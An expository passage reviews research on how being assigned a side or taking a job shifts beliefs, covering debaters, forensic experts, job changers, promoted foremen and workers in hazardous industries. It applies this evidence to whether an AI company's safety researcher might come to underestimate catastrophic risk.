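Reminding students that they could refuse raised their ratings of their freedom by about two points. If attitudes changed in proportion to felt freedom, the groups' attitudes should have differed somewhat, but any difference was probably not much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The objection by Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones is therefore strongest if dissonance begins at a threshold of freedom that both groups had already reached. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such a threshold exists.

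The critics suggested other reasons for the failure, such as a short warm-up task that might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a warm-up task could remove the effect, the effect would rarely appear in ordinary life, because people are almost always doing something beforehand. They also reviewed 104 earlier studies that used essays and varied how much choice participants had. Groups averaged about 17 people, but a study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the 104 had groups that large, and none had registered its plan in advance. When studies are this small, many can report an effect that is weak or absent, especially if researchers seldom publish failures.

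The dispute over choice matters less for the researcher at the AI company than for the theory. She can resign, but she may not be able to turn down a particular assignment without trouble. In this experiment, students who were told to write changed their views about as much as those who had agreed to. The experiment varied choice but not payment, so it did not test Festinger and Carlsmith's finding about pay.

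### Debaters who are given their side at random

The students in these experiments had little reason to argue well, but competitive debaters care about the result. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person and two online. In each debate, two pairs of speakers argued for a motion and two against. The organisers assigned sides at random and announced the motion 15 minutes before the debate, which lasted about an hour.

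Debaters were assigned sides at random, so they could not choose the side they already agreed with, as people may do when they choose an employer. The economists questioned them at the start of the competition, after the 15 minutes of preparation, and after the debate but before the judges announced the ranking. They measured beliefs in three ways.

On one motion, for example, teams argued for or against regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good, which would help the side supporting the motion. They also estimated the probability that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, which measures their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally,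 they divided a small sum between a charity that fitted one side and a neutral one.

To encourage honest answers about probabilities, the economists offered a cash prize and made the chance of winning it depend on accuracy:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. A debater who believes the statement is 60% likely to be true and says so has a 76% chance of winning, by her own estimate. If she says 70% to support her side, that chance falls to 75%. Debaters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe, although mild exaggeration lowers their chance of winning only slightly.

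At the start of the competition, debaters who would later speak for a motion had the same beliefs, on average, as those who would speak against it. The table shows how much the two groups' beliefs differed once they knew their sides.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that convenient facts are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that their side wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
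| Donation, on a scale with nine steps | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps except the one in donations before the debate are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Each gap is between two opposing sides, so a typical debater had moved only about half as far, or three to four points. The gap in beliefs about facts was 0.26 standard deviations, the same as in the essay experiment. But that experiment compared people who argued with people who did not, so the students who wrote about fees had moved roughly twice as far as the debaters on this measure.

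Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gaps between the assigned sides. The apparent changes during the debate were all small enough to be due to chance, though the study could have missed a modest narrowing. Debaters did learn opposing arguments. In the online competitions, the average number they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics did not also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. The debate therefore reduced political disagreement but left most of the disagreement created by random assignment. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this happened because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned side, whatever their politics.

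On the second day of the online competitions, the economists asked the debaters the original factual questions again. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, even though the debaters had since debated at least one unrelated motion.

More experienced debaters were less biased in their factual beliefs, but just as biased in their confidence in the assigned side's case. The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the typical number of years in the activity and 4 points among those with more. Judges at the online competitions, who know debating well, expected the bias. They predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8.

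Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. But under the scoring rule, a debater who believes the probability is 60% and reports 70% lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth 50 cents even with the larger prize. The result therefore doesn't show that people would remain biased if mistakes were expensive.

The average gap across the three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.87 that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for comparable laboratory studies. They suspect the laboratory figure is higher because researchers chose unusually divisive cases and journals favoured striking results. The gaps also varied widely between motions. On whether to hire private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. An estimate for one kind of job or one disputed question may therefore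 not hold for another.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous an offender is. These experts often use a risk-assessment instrument, a standard set of items that they score from the offender's file. Their scores resemble beliefs about risk more closely than opinions about tuition fees do, and the experts are trained and have a professional duty to be objective.

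Comparing experts in real trials would not show whether taking a side affects them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts they expect to support their case. The two sides' experts could therefore differ before they read the case file, just as an employer's recruits could differ from other people before they are hired.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues solved this problem by deception in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. According to Big Think, all the experts scored the same four files from real past cases. They scored them with two well-established instruments.

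Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen expert on the prosecution's side would give the same offender a higher score than a randomly chosen expert on the defence's side about 73% of the time. The smaller gaps imply more overlap between the two groups' scores, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that some experts are biased towards the side they think they are working for.

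Unlike the debaters, the experts were not paid for accuracy, and they gave their scores as part of a job for a client. Some may have reported what they thought the client wanted rather than what they believed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that being assigned a side affects professional judgements of risk than that it affects private beliefs.

Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so each could see how they compared with the rest. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not recognise the bias in themselves. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist interviewed for the article, described a widespread attitude in the profession as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". This makes unconscious bias more plausible, but an expert who had knowingly adjusted a score would also have good reason to deny it.

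### Why an unchosen side changes people's judgement

Dissonance theory does not easily explain what happened to the debaters or the forensic experts. The debaters and their listeners knew that a random draw had decided the sides, so the debaters had a very good excuse for saying things they didn't believe. Their beliefs had also shifted before they gave their speeches. The experts had no earlier opinion of these offenders, so a high or low score did not conflict with anything they already thought.

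Self-persuasion fits the debaters better. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments for one side will find more for that side, and may then forget that she didn't look for arguments for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this one-sided search explained part of the change in beliefs. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, so believing one's own case may give some advantage.

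Loyalty is a more natural explanation for the experts, whose task was to score a file rather than win an argument. An expert who wants to help the people who hired her may score each uncertain item in their favor. The two explanations can overlap, since a loyal expert may also search the file for whatever helps her side.

Another experiment suggests that knowing one's side affects how one takes in evidence, as well as what one says about it later. In 1995 Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a fictitious lawsuit and predict what a judge would award. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case materials disagreed more about the likely award than pairs who learned them afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues put the effect on these predictions at 0.93 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.39 in a later replication.

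The researcher at the AI company is in the less favourable position because she joins before she sees the confidential test results. An employer could measure this effect by having some candidates assess a set of results before learning whether they had the job, and others after accepting it. This would also show whether any difference existed before they had argued for the company.

Dissonance may still contribute. Some defenders of dissonance theory say that inconsistency is enough to cause it, with or without free choice, and the discomfort of the students who argued for higher fees is compatible with that. The researcher also chose her employer freely after a hard decision, unlike the debaters and experts, who did not choose their side. But these experiments show that her beliefs could drift even if dissonance had no effect on her.

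If self-persuasion is the main cause of drift, an employee's beliefs should move toward whatever her job requires her to argue. An employee who writes public statements about how well the safeguards work would become more confident in them. A colleague who has to make the strongest internal case against releasing a model might become more worried. Loyalty would have a similar effect if they identified mainly with their own teams, but it would draw both employees toward the leaders' view if they identified with the company as a whole.

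The experiments are a poor guide to how far she would move. Debaters shifted by three or four percentage points on factual questions that most of them had probably never considered, and a person who has thought about AI risk for years may be harder to move. But she could also move further, because an employee can spend years defending the same position, whereas a debater argues about a new motion every round and may change sides each time. The longest follow-up was one day, too short to show whether the effect builds up, levels off or fades.

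## Employees surveyed before and after a change of job

Some researchers have surveyed people before they took a job and again after they had settled into it, over a period of months or years. Most of the employers were ordinary firms, and nobody asked about the chance of a catastrophe. But these people worked in jobs they had chosen, and their opinions did not move steadily toward their employer's.

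### Business graduates and their employers

In 1968 Pieters, Hundert and Beer asked people what they wanted from a job and how well their current employer and an organization they had not chosen would provide it. The current employer scored better for 81% of them. They may have chosen well, come to favour the employer because they had chosen it, or liked the job more as they got to know it. A single survey of people already in their jobs can't distinguish between these explanations.

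In a study published in 1966, the psychologist Victor Vroom asked graduate students in industrial management, before they chose a job, to name the three organizations they most wanted to work for. They rated how important each of 15 goals was to them, and how much each organization would help them reach it. Vroom scored each organization by the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The score is close to 1 if a student expects the organization to help most with the goals she values most and least with those she values least, and about 0 if the two sets of ratings are unrelated. Later, 76% of the students chose the highest-scoring organization among those that offered them jobs.

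Vroom repeated the questions soon after the students had chosen. He and Edward Deci questioned them again one year and three and a half years after they started work. In 1975 Lawler, Kuleck, Rhode and Sorensen published a similar study of people choosing between accounting firms. Participants rated each firm from 1 (extremely desirable) to 9 (extremely undesirable). Shumway's *A Longitudinal Expectancy Analysis of Occupational Choice* (1978) reports the average scores for the employer people chose.

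| When people answered | Vroom and Deci (higher is better) | Lawler and colleagues (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.51 | 2.6 |
| Soon after choosing | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| After one year at work | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| After three and a half years | 0.42 | – |

In both studies, people's opinion of the employer rose just after they chose it and had fallen by a year into the job. Vroom and Deci found a similar pattern when they asked directly how attractive the organization was. The accountants kept more than half of their gain, and their decline was small enough that it may have been chance, while Vroom's graduates ended below where they had started. Shumway gives no sample sizes for these averages, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference between the two groups is.

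Vroom and Deci thought dissonance explained both the rise and the fall. In their view, people talked themselves into expecting too much after choosing a job, and a year later they reacted to the job falling short of those expectations. If each new choice brings fresh enthusiasm, the newest arrivals should be the most satisfied. Vroom and Deci tested this on 12 people who had changed jobs during the study and had been in the new one for between one and 23 months. Newer arrivals did tend to be more satisfied. The correlation between time in the job and satisfaction was −0.63, though with only 12 people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.09 to −0.88. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people enjoy a new job because it is new.

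### Other reasons for the rise

Some of the first rise could come from the problem Chen and Risen identified, that a choice reveals what a person already liked. Suppose an accountant gives three firms the same rating, but his real opinion of each differs from that rating by about a point, up or down. If he joins the firm he likes best, his next rating of it will be 0.85 points higher on average, even though his opinion has not changed. With two firms, the figure is 0.56. Lawler and colleagues found a rise of 1.3 points, so rating errors of this size would produce two-fifths to two-thirds of it.

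The one-point error is assumed, but such ratings are certainly noisy. Shumway cites work by DeLeo and Pritchard in which people rated the outcomes of a job twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.60. Vroom's score may be noisier still, because it is a correlation from just 15 pairs of ratings. If it was typically wrong by 0.2, and a student's three organizations started with equal scores, the same arithmetic gives a rise of 0.17, the same as Vroom found.

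That is close to the largest effect that errors of this size could produce. Many of the students chose an organization that already had the highest score, and a choice adds less information when one option starts well ahead. The top score is also more likely than the others to have been raised by error, so it should tend to fall when measured again. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise in either study.

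Learning could account for the rest. Lawler and colleagues took their first ratings before the accountants had applied. By the time the accountants chose, they had been through interviews, had an offer in hand and knew much more about each firm. Suppose what they learned typically changed an accountant's rating of each firm by a point and a half, up for some firms and down for others. If he then chose the firm he rated highest out of three he had first rated equally, his rating of it would have risen by about 1.3 points before he chose, without any need to justify a decision.

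The change can come before a person accepts a job. Sheridan, Richards and Slocum followed nursing graduates for five months as they looked for hospital work. After every interview, they asked each nurse if she could name the job she would accept, even if she had no offer yet. Nearly all decided one to 18 weeks before formally accepting. What they wanted from a job changed between the start of the search and this decision, then stayed the same until they accepted.

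As Shumway points out, dissonance may begin with the private decision, which a nurse may not be able to date herself. If so, a survey can hardly ever measure beliefs as they were before the choice. The researcher at the AI developer may have settled on the company months before she signed, perhaps before it had advertised the post. A baseline taken when she applied could already include part of the change.

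Laboratory work with invented job offers supports the idea that beliefs start to change before people take a job. In an experiment with 80 students, Simon (2004) found that their assessments of what each of two jobs offered had shifted in favour of one job before they committed themselves to it. Simon (2008) gave similar materials to 28 students and measured their preferences before they saw the choice, just after they decided and a week later. The shift was temporary. However, these students did not have to live with their decision or defend it a week later, as people in real jobs do.

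People may like a job less just after choosing it, then come to like it more. In 1964 Elaine Walster published an experiment in which men newly drafted into the US Army chose between two kinds of work they would do for the next two years. Men who rated the two again after four minutes had become less keen on the one they had picked. Other men, who waited 15 minutes, had become keener on it, and after 90 minutes there was little difference either way. Shumway doubts that such regret adds much to the explanation of what happens after a choice, but the experiment suggests that a survey's results can depend on how soon after the choice people are asked.

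### What disappointment on the job implies

The later fall can also be explained without dissonance. An applicant forms her impression of each employer from a few interviews, a visit and what recruiters tell her, so some impressions will be too favourable by chance. The employer that looks best is more likely than the others to be one she has overrated. If three employers are equally good and her impression of each is typically wrong by a point, the one she picks will look, on average, 0.85 points better than it is. She will therefore tend to be disappointed even if she judged each employer without bias. Recruiters who oversell the job will make the disappointment worse.

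Vroom's graduates rated their employers lower after one year of work than they had as students, and their ratings had barely changed two and a half years later. They seem to have learned what the job was like and then stopped changing their minds. Whatever caused the fall, it counts against a simple account in which people keep adjusting their opinions to fit the job. If every day at work gave employees another reason to think well of their employer, their ratings should have held steady or risen during the first year.

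But daily experience could correct their judgements. An employee finds out within months whether her boss listens to her and whether she gets home for dinner, but not whether the company's products will cause a catastrophe. So she could grow tired of the company while her estimate of the danger kept falling. On Festinger's account, disappointment might even add to the pressure to lower that estimate. If the work is dull or the managers are poor, she has fewer good reasons for having joined and needs the remaining ones more. One of those may be her belief that the company makes the world safer.

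People's expectations of a job can matter long after they start it. *A six year longitudinal study of graduate expectations* followed graduates in the United Kingdom from a few weeks before they started work until five or six years afterwards. Their job satisfaction and commitment to the organization were correlated with both how much they had expected and how closely the job matched their expectations. This doesn't prove that expectations caused the differences, because optimistic people might both expect more and report more satisfaction.

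Employers can lower applicants' expectations by telling them about the bad side of a job. In a 1977 review, John Wanous found that recruits who received such a warning were consistently less likely to quit. He discussed three possible reasons. The warning may deter people whom the job would not suit, or it may prepare the others for what they find. The third reason, from dissonance theory, is that applicants who hear the truth feel freer to refuse, so those who accept become more committed to their decision.

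None of the three explanations has convincingly more support than the others, but the third has an odd implication for contested employers. If an AI developer tells candidates frankly how dangerous its products could be, those who join might find it harder to change their minds about having done so. Under the first explanation, this frankness would only change who accepts the job.

Asking employees what they used to think is a poor substitute for surveying them before and after they change jobs. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions of Preference Consistency*, followed two groups of graduating job seekers for a year each and found that they thought their preferences were more stable than they were. This illusion was associated with greater well-being and better job search results, so the job seekers had little reason to notice it. An employee who sincerely says she has always thought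 the risk was about 8% may once have put it at 20%.

### Factory workers who became foremen or union stewards

Vroom's graduates all moved from university into employment, so there was no comparison group of similar people who stayed behind. Seymour Lieberman's 1956 study, *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants*, had such a group, and its subjects closely resembled Festinger's hypothetical foreman.

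In the autumn of 1951, nearly all of the roughly 2,350 workers at an American appliance company filled in a questionnaire about the company, its managers and their union. Over about the next nine months, management promoted 23 of them to foreman, and another 35 became union stewards, who represent their workmates in disputes with management. At the end of 1952, Lieberman gave the same questionnaire to both groups and to workers who had stayed in their old jobs, whom he had matched to the new foremen and stewards by background and earlier attitudes.

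The new foremen had become more favourable to the company and its managers, and more critical of the union. They also thought better of the incentive pay system, which many workers disliked. Their matched workmates had changed less. The new stewards had moved toward the union's positions, such as promotion by seniority rather than ability, but less than the foremen had moved toward management's. Lieberman thought this was because a foreman leaves his old work completely, while a steward still spends most of the day at his machine, among the same people, and may hold the post for only a year.

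Management may well have preferred men who already liked the company, but the matched workers had liked it about as much in 1951, so selection at hire is a weak explanation. However, a man who was about to become keener on management for his own reasons might have been more likely to seek promotion. A questionnaire from the year before would not have shown this, so matching could not account for it.

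Lieberman was able to run a second test after a recession led the company to cut its supervisory staff. By 1954, eight of the 23 new foremen had been sent back to the shop floor and 12 were still foremen. The 12 had kept their new attitudes or moved further in the same direction. On most questions, the eight had moved back toward the views they had held as workers. Fourteen of the stewards had also become ordinary workers again, but their attitudes had changed so little as stewards that any reversal was harder to see.

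This reversal suggests that the foremen's opinions depended on the position they held and the people around them. A foreman eats with other foremen, hears about production problems from the managers' side and has to enforce rules he used to complain about. A demotion ends all of this. If he had changed his mind mainly to justify accepting the promotion, it is less clear why he should change it back, since he had still accepted it and had not chosen to give it up. The promotion also brought higher pay and standing, which should have left little dissonance to reduce.

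The result is still consistent with the theory. A demoted man may have had something new to reconcile, because working on the shop floor clashes with a belief that management is always right, just as giving orders clashes with a belief that it is always wrong. Lieberman thought that new colleagues and the need to make attitudes consistent with actions could both have contributed. But the men also had reason to resent the managers who demoted them, and on a questionnaire this resentment would look the same as a return to their old opinions. With only eight men, Lieberman could not separate the two explanations.

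If the safety researcher resembles the foremen, much of any change in her views should disappear after she leaves, unless she goes to a similar employer and keeps the same friends. Her views might change less if she works in a small safety team and still spends much of her time with university colleagues, since she would then be in some ways more like the stewards, whose views moved less. However, the stewards had been elected to represent the other side, while the company would pay her and decide whether to keep her team.

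### Draft lotteries and changes of chief executive

Employers rarely hire by lottery, but armies have often recruited that way. Argentina used to draft young men by lottery, using the last three digits of their identity numbers. In *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (2022), Ertola Navajas and colleagues compared men whose draw made them more likely to serve with men whose draw spared them. They concluded that service made men more likely to hold what they call a military mindset, and that the effect lasted for years after their service ended.

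Selection can't explain the change, because the lottery drafted men by identity number, which has nothing to do with what they think of the army. Nor can a need to justify a free choice, because the conscripts had not chosen to join. Their beliefs still moved toward the army's, as the debaters' beliefs moved toward a side they had not chosen to argue. The change lasted, unlike most of the changes in the demoted foremen's attitudes. Young men who spend a year away from home under military discipline may be easier to change permanently than factory workers in the middle of their careers.

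*Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson and colleagues, 2012) measured German recruits' personalities before and after military training. The men had first answered questionnaires at school, when Germany required young men to do either military or civilian service. Those who later entered the military were already less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experience than those who didn't. After training, they were also less agreeable than a comparison group, and the difference persisted five years later, when they were at university or in other jobs. So the soldiers differed from other men partly because of who enlisted and partly because of what happened afterwards. But agreeableness is a broad trait, and a change in it is weak evidence of whether recruits came to share their officers' opinions.

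The prospect of military service can push people the other way. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a panel of American high-school students interviewed in 1965, before the Vietnam draft lottery of 1969 assigned numbers by date of birth. Men whose numbers put them at high risk of being called up became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. The effect did not depend on whether they had entered the military, so it was not a result of serving. These men turned against the institution because it threatened them personally, whereas a well-paid employee's self-interest would normally make her more favorable to her employer.

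Some of the clearest evidence on political views inside companies comes from changes of chief executive, when most of the staff stay. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2020) compared the campaign donations of chief executives and their employees in the United States. Employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. This could easily be because people prefer to work for a boss who shares their politics. But the pattern also held when chief executives left, including when they retired or died, and employees' politics are unlikely to have caused those departures.

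Employees can donate to a candidate they don't agree with. American donation records are public, so someone who hopes for promotion may donate to the candidate her bosses favor. The study therefore shows that employers influence their staff's political behavior, but not how much they influence what staff privately believe.

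## How workers in hazardous industries judge the hazard

Miners and chemical workers have a good reason to judge the danger of their jobs accurately, because misjudging it could harm their health. But going to work afraid is unpleasant, so they also have a reason to think the job safer than it is. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this conflict in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982).

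### A model of workers who choose what to believe

According to FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), Akerlof and Dickens argue that people take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, later come to believe that the jobs aren't hazardous, and therefore don't buy safety equipment. A post on Econlib describes these workers as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational when an accurate belief would do them more harm than good.

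A simplified version of the model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the true probability of an accident.
- *b* is the probability the worker believes.
- *L* is what an accident would cost her.
- *s* is the price of safety equipment, which removes the danger completely.
- *F* is the cost of the fear she would feel if she believed the true probability.

Her fear grows in proportion to the probability she believes:

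cost of fear = F × b ÷ p

She buys the equipment only if the loss she expects given her belief, b × L, is at least s. The lowest belief at which she will buy it is therefore s ÷ L.

Suppose that the true risk of an accident is 10%, an accident would cost a worker 100, and safety equipment that prevents it costs 6. The equipment is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of 10, but she will buy it only if she thinks the risk is at least 6%. The table shows the true cost of three beliefs about the risk for a worker who is very prone to fear (F = 10) and for one who is less so (F = 5).

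| Belief | Does she buy? | Total cost if F = 10 | Total cost if F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 10 (expected accident) | 10 (expected accident) |
| 6% | Yes | 6 (fear) + 6 (equipment) = 12 | 3 (fear) + 6 (equipment) = 9 |
| 10%, the truth | Yes | 10 (fear) + 6 (equipment) = 16 | 5 (fear) + 6 (equipment) = 11 |

The more fearful worker does best to believe that the job is perfectly safe and go without protection. The other does best to believe the risk is 6% and buy the equipment. No other belief is better for either worker, because a belief between zero and 6% brings some fear without protection, and one above 6% brings more fear without more protection. Even the worker who buys the equipment underestimates the danger, because believing the true risk would cost her 11.

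In Akerlof and Dickens's model, which has two periods, safety equipment becomes available only in the second. A worker who wants to be ready to buy it has to live with her fear until then. She can therefore both experience fear and pay for equipment, even though she has nothing left to fear once she has the equipment.

In general, a worker prefers to think the job safe when buying the equipment, plus the least fear that would make her buy it, costs more than the expected accident:

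F × s ÷ (p × L) + s > p × L

This can be rearranged to show how costly fear has to be:

F > p × L × (p × L − s) ÷ s

In the example, the threshold is 10 × 4 ÷ 6, or about 6.7. It would be 40 if the equipment cost 2, and 1.1 if it cost 9. Denial is therefore most likely when protection is only slightly better than going without.

The model also provides an argument for regulation. If the law requires everyone to use the equipment, the fearful worker can believe that the job is safe and still be protected. Her total cost is then 6, compared with at least 10 if she decides on her own. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety legislation is needed. But FEE objected that legislators and officials are also subject to dissonance and can exploit it in voters.

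### Whether people can choose their beliefs

Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that a belief lasts once adopted. The assumption about control is the most controversial, because most people can't decide to believe that a job is safe.

Akerlof and Dickens argued that people can influence their beliefs by choosing where they get their information. For example, a worker can skip the safety briefing and eat lunch with a colleague who doesn't take the fumes seriously. That is plausible, but in the model she also seems to need to know that the true risk is 10% to work out that she would be better off believing it is zero. It is hard to see how she could then forget the true risk.

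One way around this is to treat the calculation as a description of where her habits lead. Each time a warning upsets her, she pays a little less attention to the next one, without ever deciding to deceive herself. But then there is no reason for her belief to stop falling at 6%, the lowest level at which she would still protect herself, so she may be less safe than the model implies.

Some later models penalize self-deception. In *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023), the penalty grows as a person's belief moves away from the evidence. Suppose it rises with the square of the distance, so that when the evidence points to 10%, the penalty is 5 for believing zero and 0.8 for believing 6%. The fearful worker's total would then be 15 if she believed zero and 12.8 if she believed 6%, so she would buy the equipment after all. In this model, beliefs tend to match whatever action a person has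 chosen, and they might change if she had to act differently. That pattern fits the demoted foremen in Lieberman's study, whose opinions mostly moved back after they returned to the shop floor.

"The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance," by Akerlof and Dickens, describes workers who play down danger to avoid fear rather than inconsistency. Someone ordered to do dangerous work would have the same motive as someone who volunteered for it. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in its usual form, predicts that the volunteer's beliefs would change more.

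A safety researcher at an AI developer has less to lose from a false belief about risk than these workers do. The fearful worker who believes the risk is zero bears the whole expected loss of 10 herself, which limits how attractive denial can be. Suppose instead that the danger is an AI catastrophe, and the researcher can protect herself only by resigning in protest, which would leave her worse off by 6. If her protest would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, it would reduce her expected loss by only 0.1. On purely selfish grounds she should never resign, whatever she believes, so a realistic belief only makes her afraid. To stay realistic, she needs some other motive, such as concern for the other people a catastrophe would kill or pride in getting the answer right.

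### Employees waiting to return to work in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test whether people adjust their beliefs to reduce fear. For *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2024), Orhun, Cohn and Raymond surveyed American employees in May 2020. These employees were on furlough or working from home and had no choice about going back to their workplaces. They were due to return on different dates, which they did not set.

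The sample included more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, where one of the researchers worked. People due back at work soon were more optimistic about the infection risk of returning than those due back later. They were also more pessimistic about the risk of staying at home, so the extra danger of going to work looked smaller to them. The distortion varied with how much was at stake and how close the return date was.

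Selection at hire does not easily explain these results, because people had taken these jobs before the pandemic and could not have chosen them based on infection risk. They had not yet gone back to work, so they had not learned from experience that the workplace was safe. They also had no free choice to justify. Fear of what was coming is a more natural explanation.

Other explanations are possible, because the comparison is between different people. Employers with good precautions, or in places with few infections, may have reopened first, and their staff would have been right to worry less about work. But that would not easily explain why the same staff worried more about staying at home.

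If the finding carries over to AI companies, an employee would be under the most pressure to lower her estimate of the risk when the danger seemed close, for example in the weeks before her company released a model she thought unsafe. She might give a higher estimate at a quieter time.

### How well workers know the risks of their own jobs

Workers in dangerous industries do not generally deny that their work is dangerous. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 American workers in which the share who considered their jobs dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, such as the manufacture of women's outerwear, 24% of workers considered their jobs dangerous.

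This shows that workers can tell a dangerous industry from a safe one, but not that they judge the size of the risk correctly. If all workers underestimated their risk by half, a worker facing a 10% risk would say 5% and one facing 2% would say 1%, so the more dangerous job would still get the higher estimate.

Workers also respond to warnings. In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), Viscusi and O'Connor studied 335 employees of three large American chemical companies. According to *Individual Updating of Subjective Probability of Homicide Victimization* (2023), the employees marked their job's risk on a line from very safe to dangerous, with the average rate of accidents and illness in American private companies as a reference point. They then read a hazard label and answered again. Their new ratings reflected both their earlier ratings and what the label said, as Bayes' rule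 requires.

This is good evidence against the idea that workers ignore bad news about their jobs. But a person can update sensibly from a starting point that is already too low. In a simple form of Bayes' rule, the new estimate is an average of the old one and the one the label implies, weighted by how reliable each is. Suppose a worker believes 10%, the label implies 30%, and she gives her own estimate twice the weight:

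new estimate = (2 × 10% + 30%) ÷ 3 = 16.7%

If drift had already lowered her estimate from 10% to 4%, the same label would raise it to only 12.7%. Her estimate would still be four points too low, even though she had treated the label correctly.

The experimenters also showed the employees the label, so the experiment did not test whether the employees would have looked for that information themselves. In Akerlof and Dickens's account, people protect a comfortable belief mainly by not looking for such information.

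Familiarity seems to make people underestimate some dangers and not others. Seabury, Reville and colleagues reviewed several surveys of this in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (2005). Rundmo (1992) surveyed 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms and found that they associated risk mostly with disasters and major accidents rather than with their routine tasks. Zimolong found that construction workers usually underestimated the risks of tasks they did often and overestimated those of unfamiliar ones. Railway workers who coupled and uncoupled train cars overestimated the risks of tasks with a dangerous reputation.

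Some of this could be a change only in how workers feel about the danger. Yang (2025) cites Akerlof and Dickens for the idea that people in risky industries may gradually become desensitized to danger and care less about safety regulations. A worker could stop worrying and still estimate the same probability of harm.

However, Seabury and colleagues also cite evidence that the more experience workers have of a hazard without being harmed, the more confident they become that they can control it. Part of this change in belief may be justified, because a person who has done a task safely a thousand times has learned something about how dangerous it is.

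An AI researcher who works with advanced models every day might reason in the same way, but she has far less to learn from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose she begins with a 20% chance of one within 20 years, spread evenly at one percentage point a year. After two years without a catastrophe, 18 of the original 20 points remain, out of the 98 that are still possible:

18 ÷ 98 = 18.4%

Two quiet years therefore justify a fall from 20% to about 18%. They justify an even smaller fall if she always expected the danger to come from later, more capable models. If her estimate is now 8%, she needs another reason for most of the change.

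Seabury and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which people judge each exposure to a danger separately without adding them up. A worker who faces a 1% chance of serious injury every year has a 26% chance of at least one such injury in 30 years. If she asks each year whether she is likely to be seriously injured that year, and correctly answers no each time, she could easily underestimate the 30-year risk.

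### Optimists are more likely to take dangerous jobs

Even if nobody ever changed their mind, people in hazardous jobs would tend to underestimate the hazard. Suppose a job has a true accident risk of 10%, and four people considering it put the risk at 4, 8, 12 and 16%. Their average estimate is correct. If the pay attracts only those who think the risk is below 10%, the two who take the job will estimate it at 6% on average.

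Chikitani (2021), in a thesis on how American workers value the risk of death, argues that employed people are relatively optimistic about the dangers they face for this reason. Chikitani estimates that, because of this optimism, economists who assume workers know the official risks understate by about 33% what those workers would pay for a little more safety.

Experience can then correct the optimism. Chikitani found that only workers fairly new to a job quit in response to its dangers, which suggests that people learn about the risk after they start. If so, working in a dangerous industry may raise a person's estimate of the danger, but only when workers can see or hear about accidents.

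Some groups of workers seem not to learn the risks of their jobs well. Singleton, in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared American workers' own reports of their exposure to death on the job with actual fatality risks. The two were barely related among workers without a high school diploma, as one would expect if those in more dangerous occupations underestimated the risk. The relationship was strongest among more educated workers.

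Education does not reliably protect workers from misjudging a hazard, though. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* cites Akerlof and Dickens for cases in which well-educated employees who worked with hazardous chemicals greatly underestimated the risks. Akerlof and Dickens use these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases show that such denial happens but not how common it is.

### Experts whose views differ by employer

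Toxicologists judge chemical hazards for a living and have training that a factory worker may lack. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, about the dangers of chemicals, and found that the toxicologists were far less worried than the residents.

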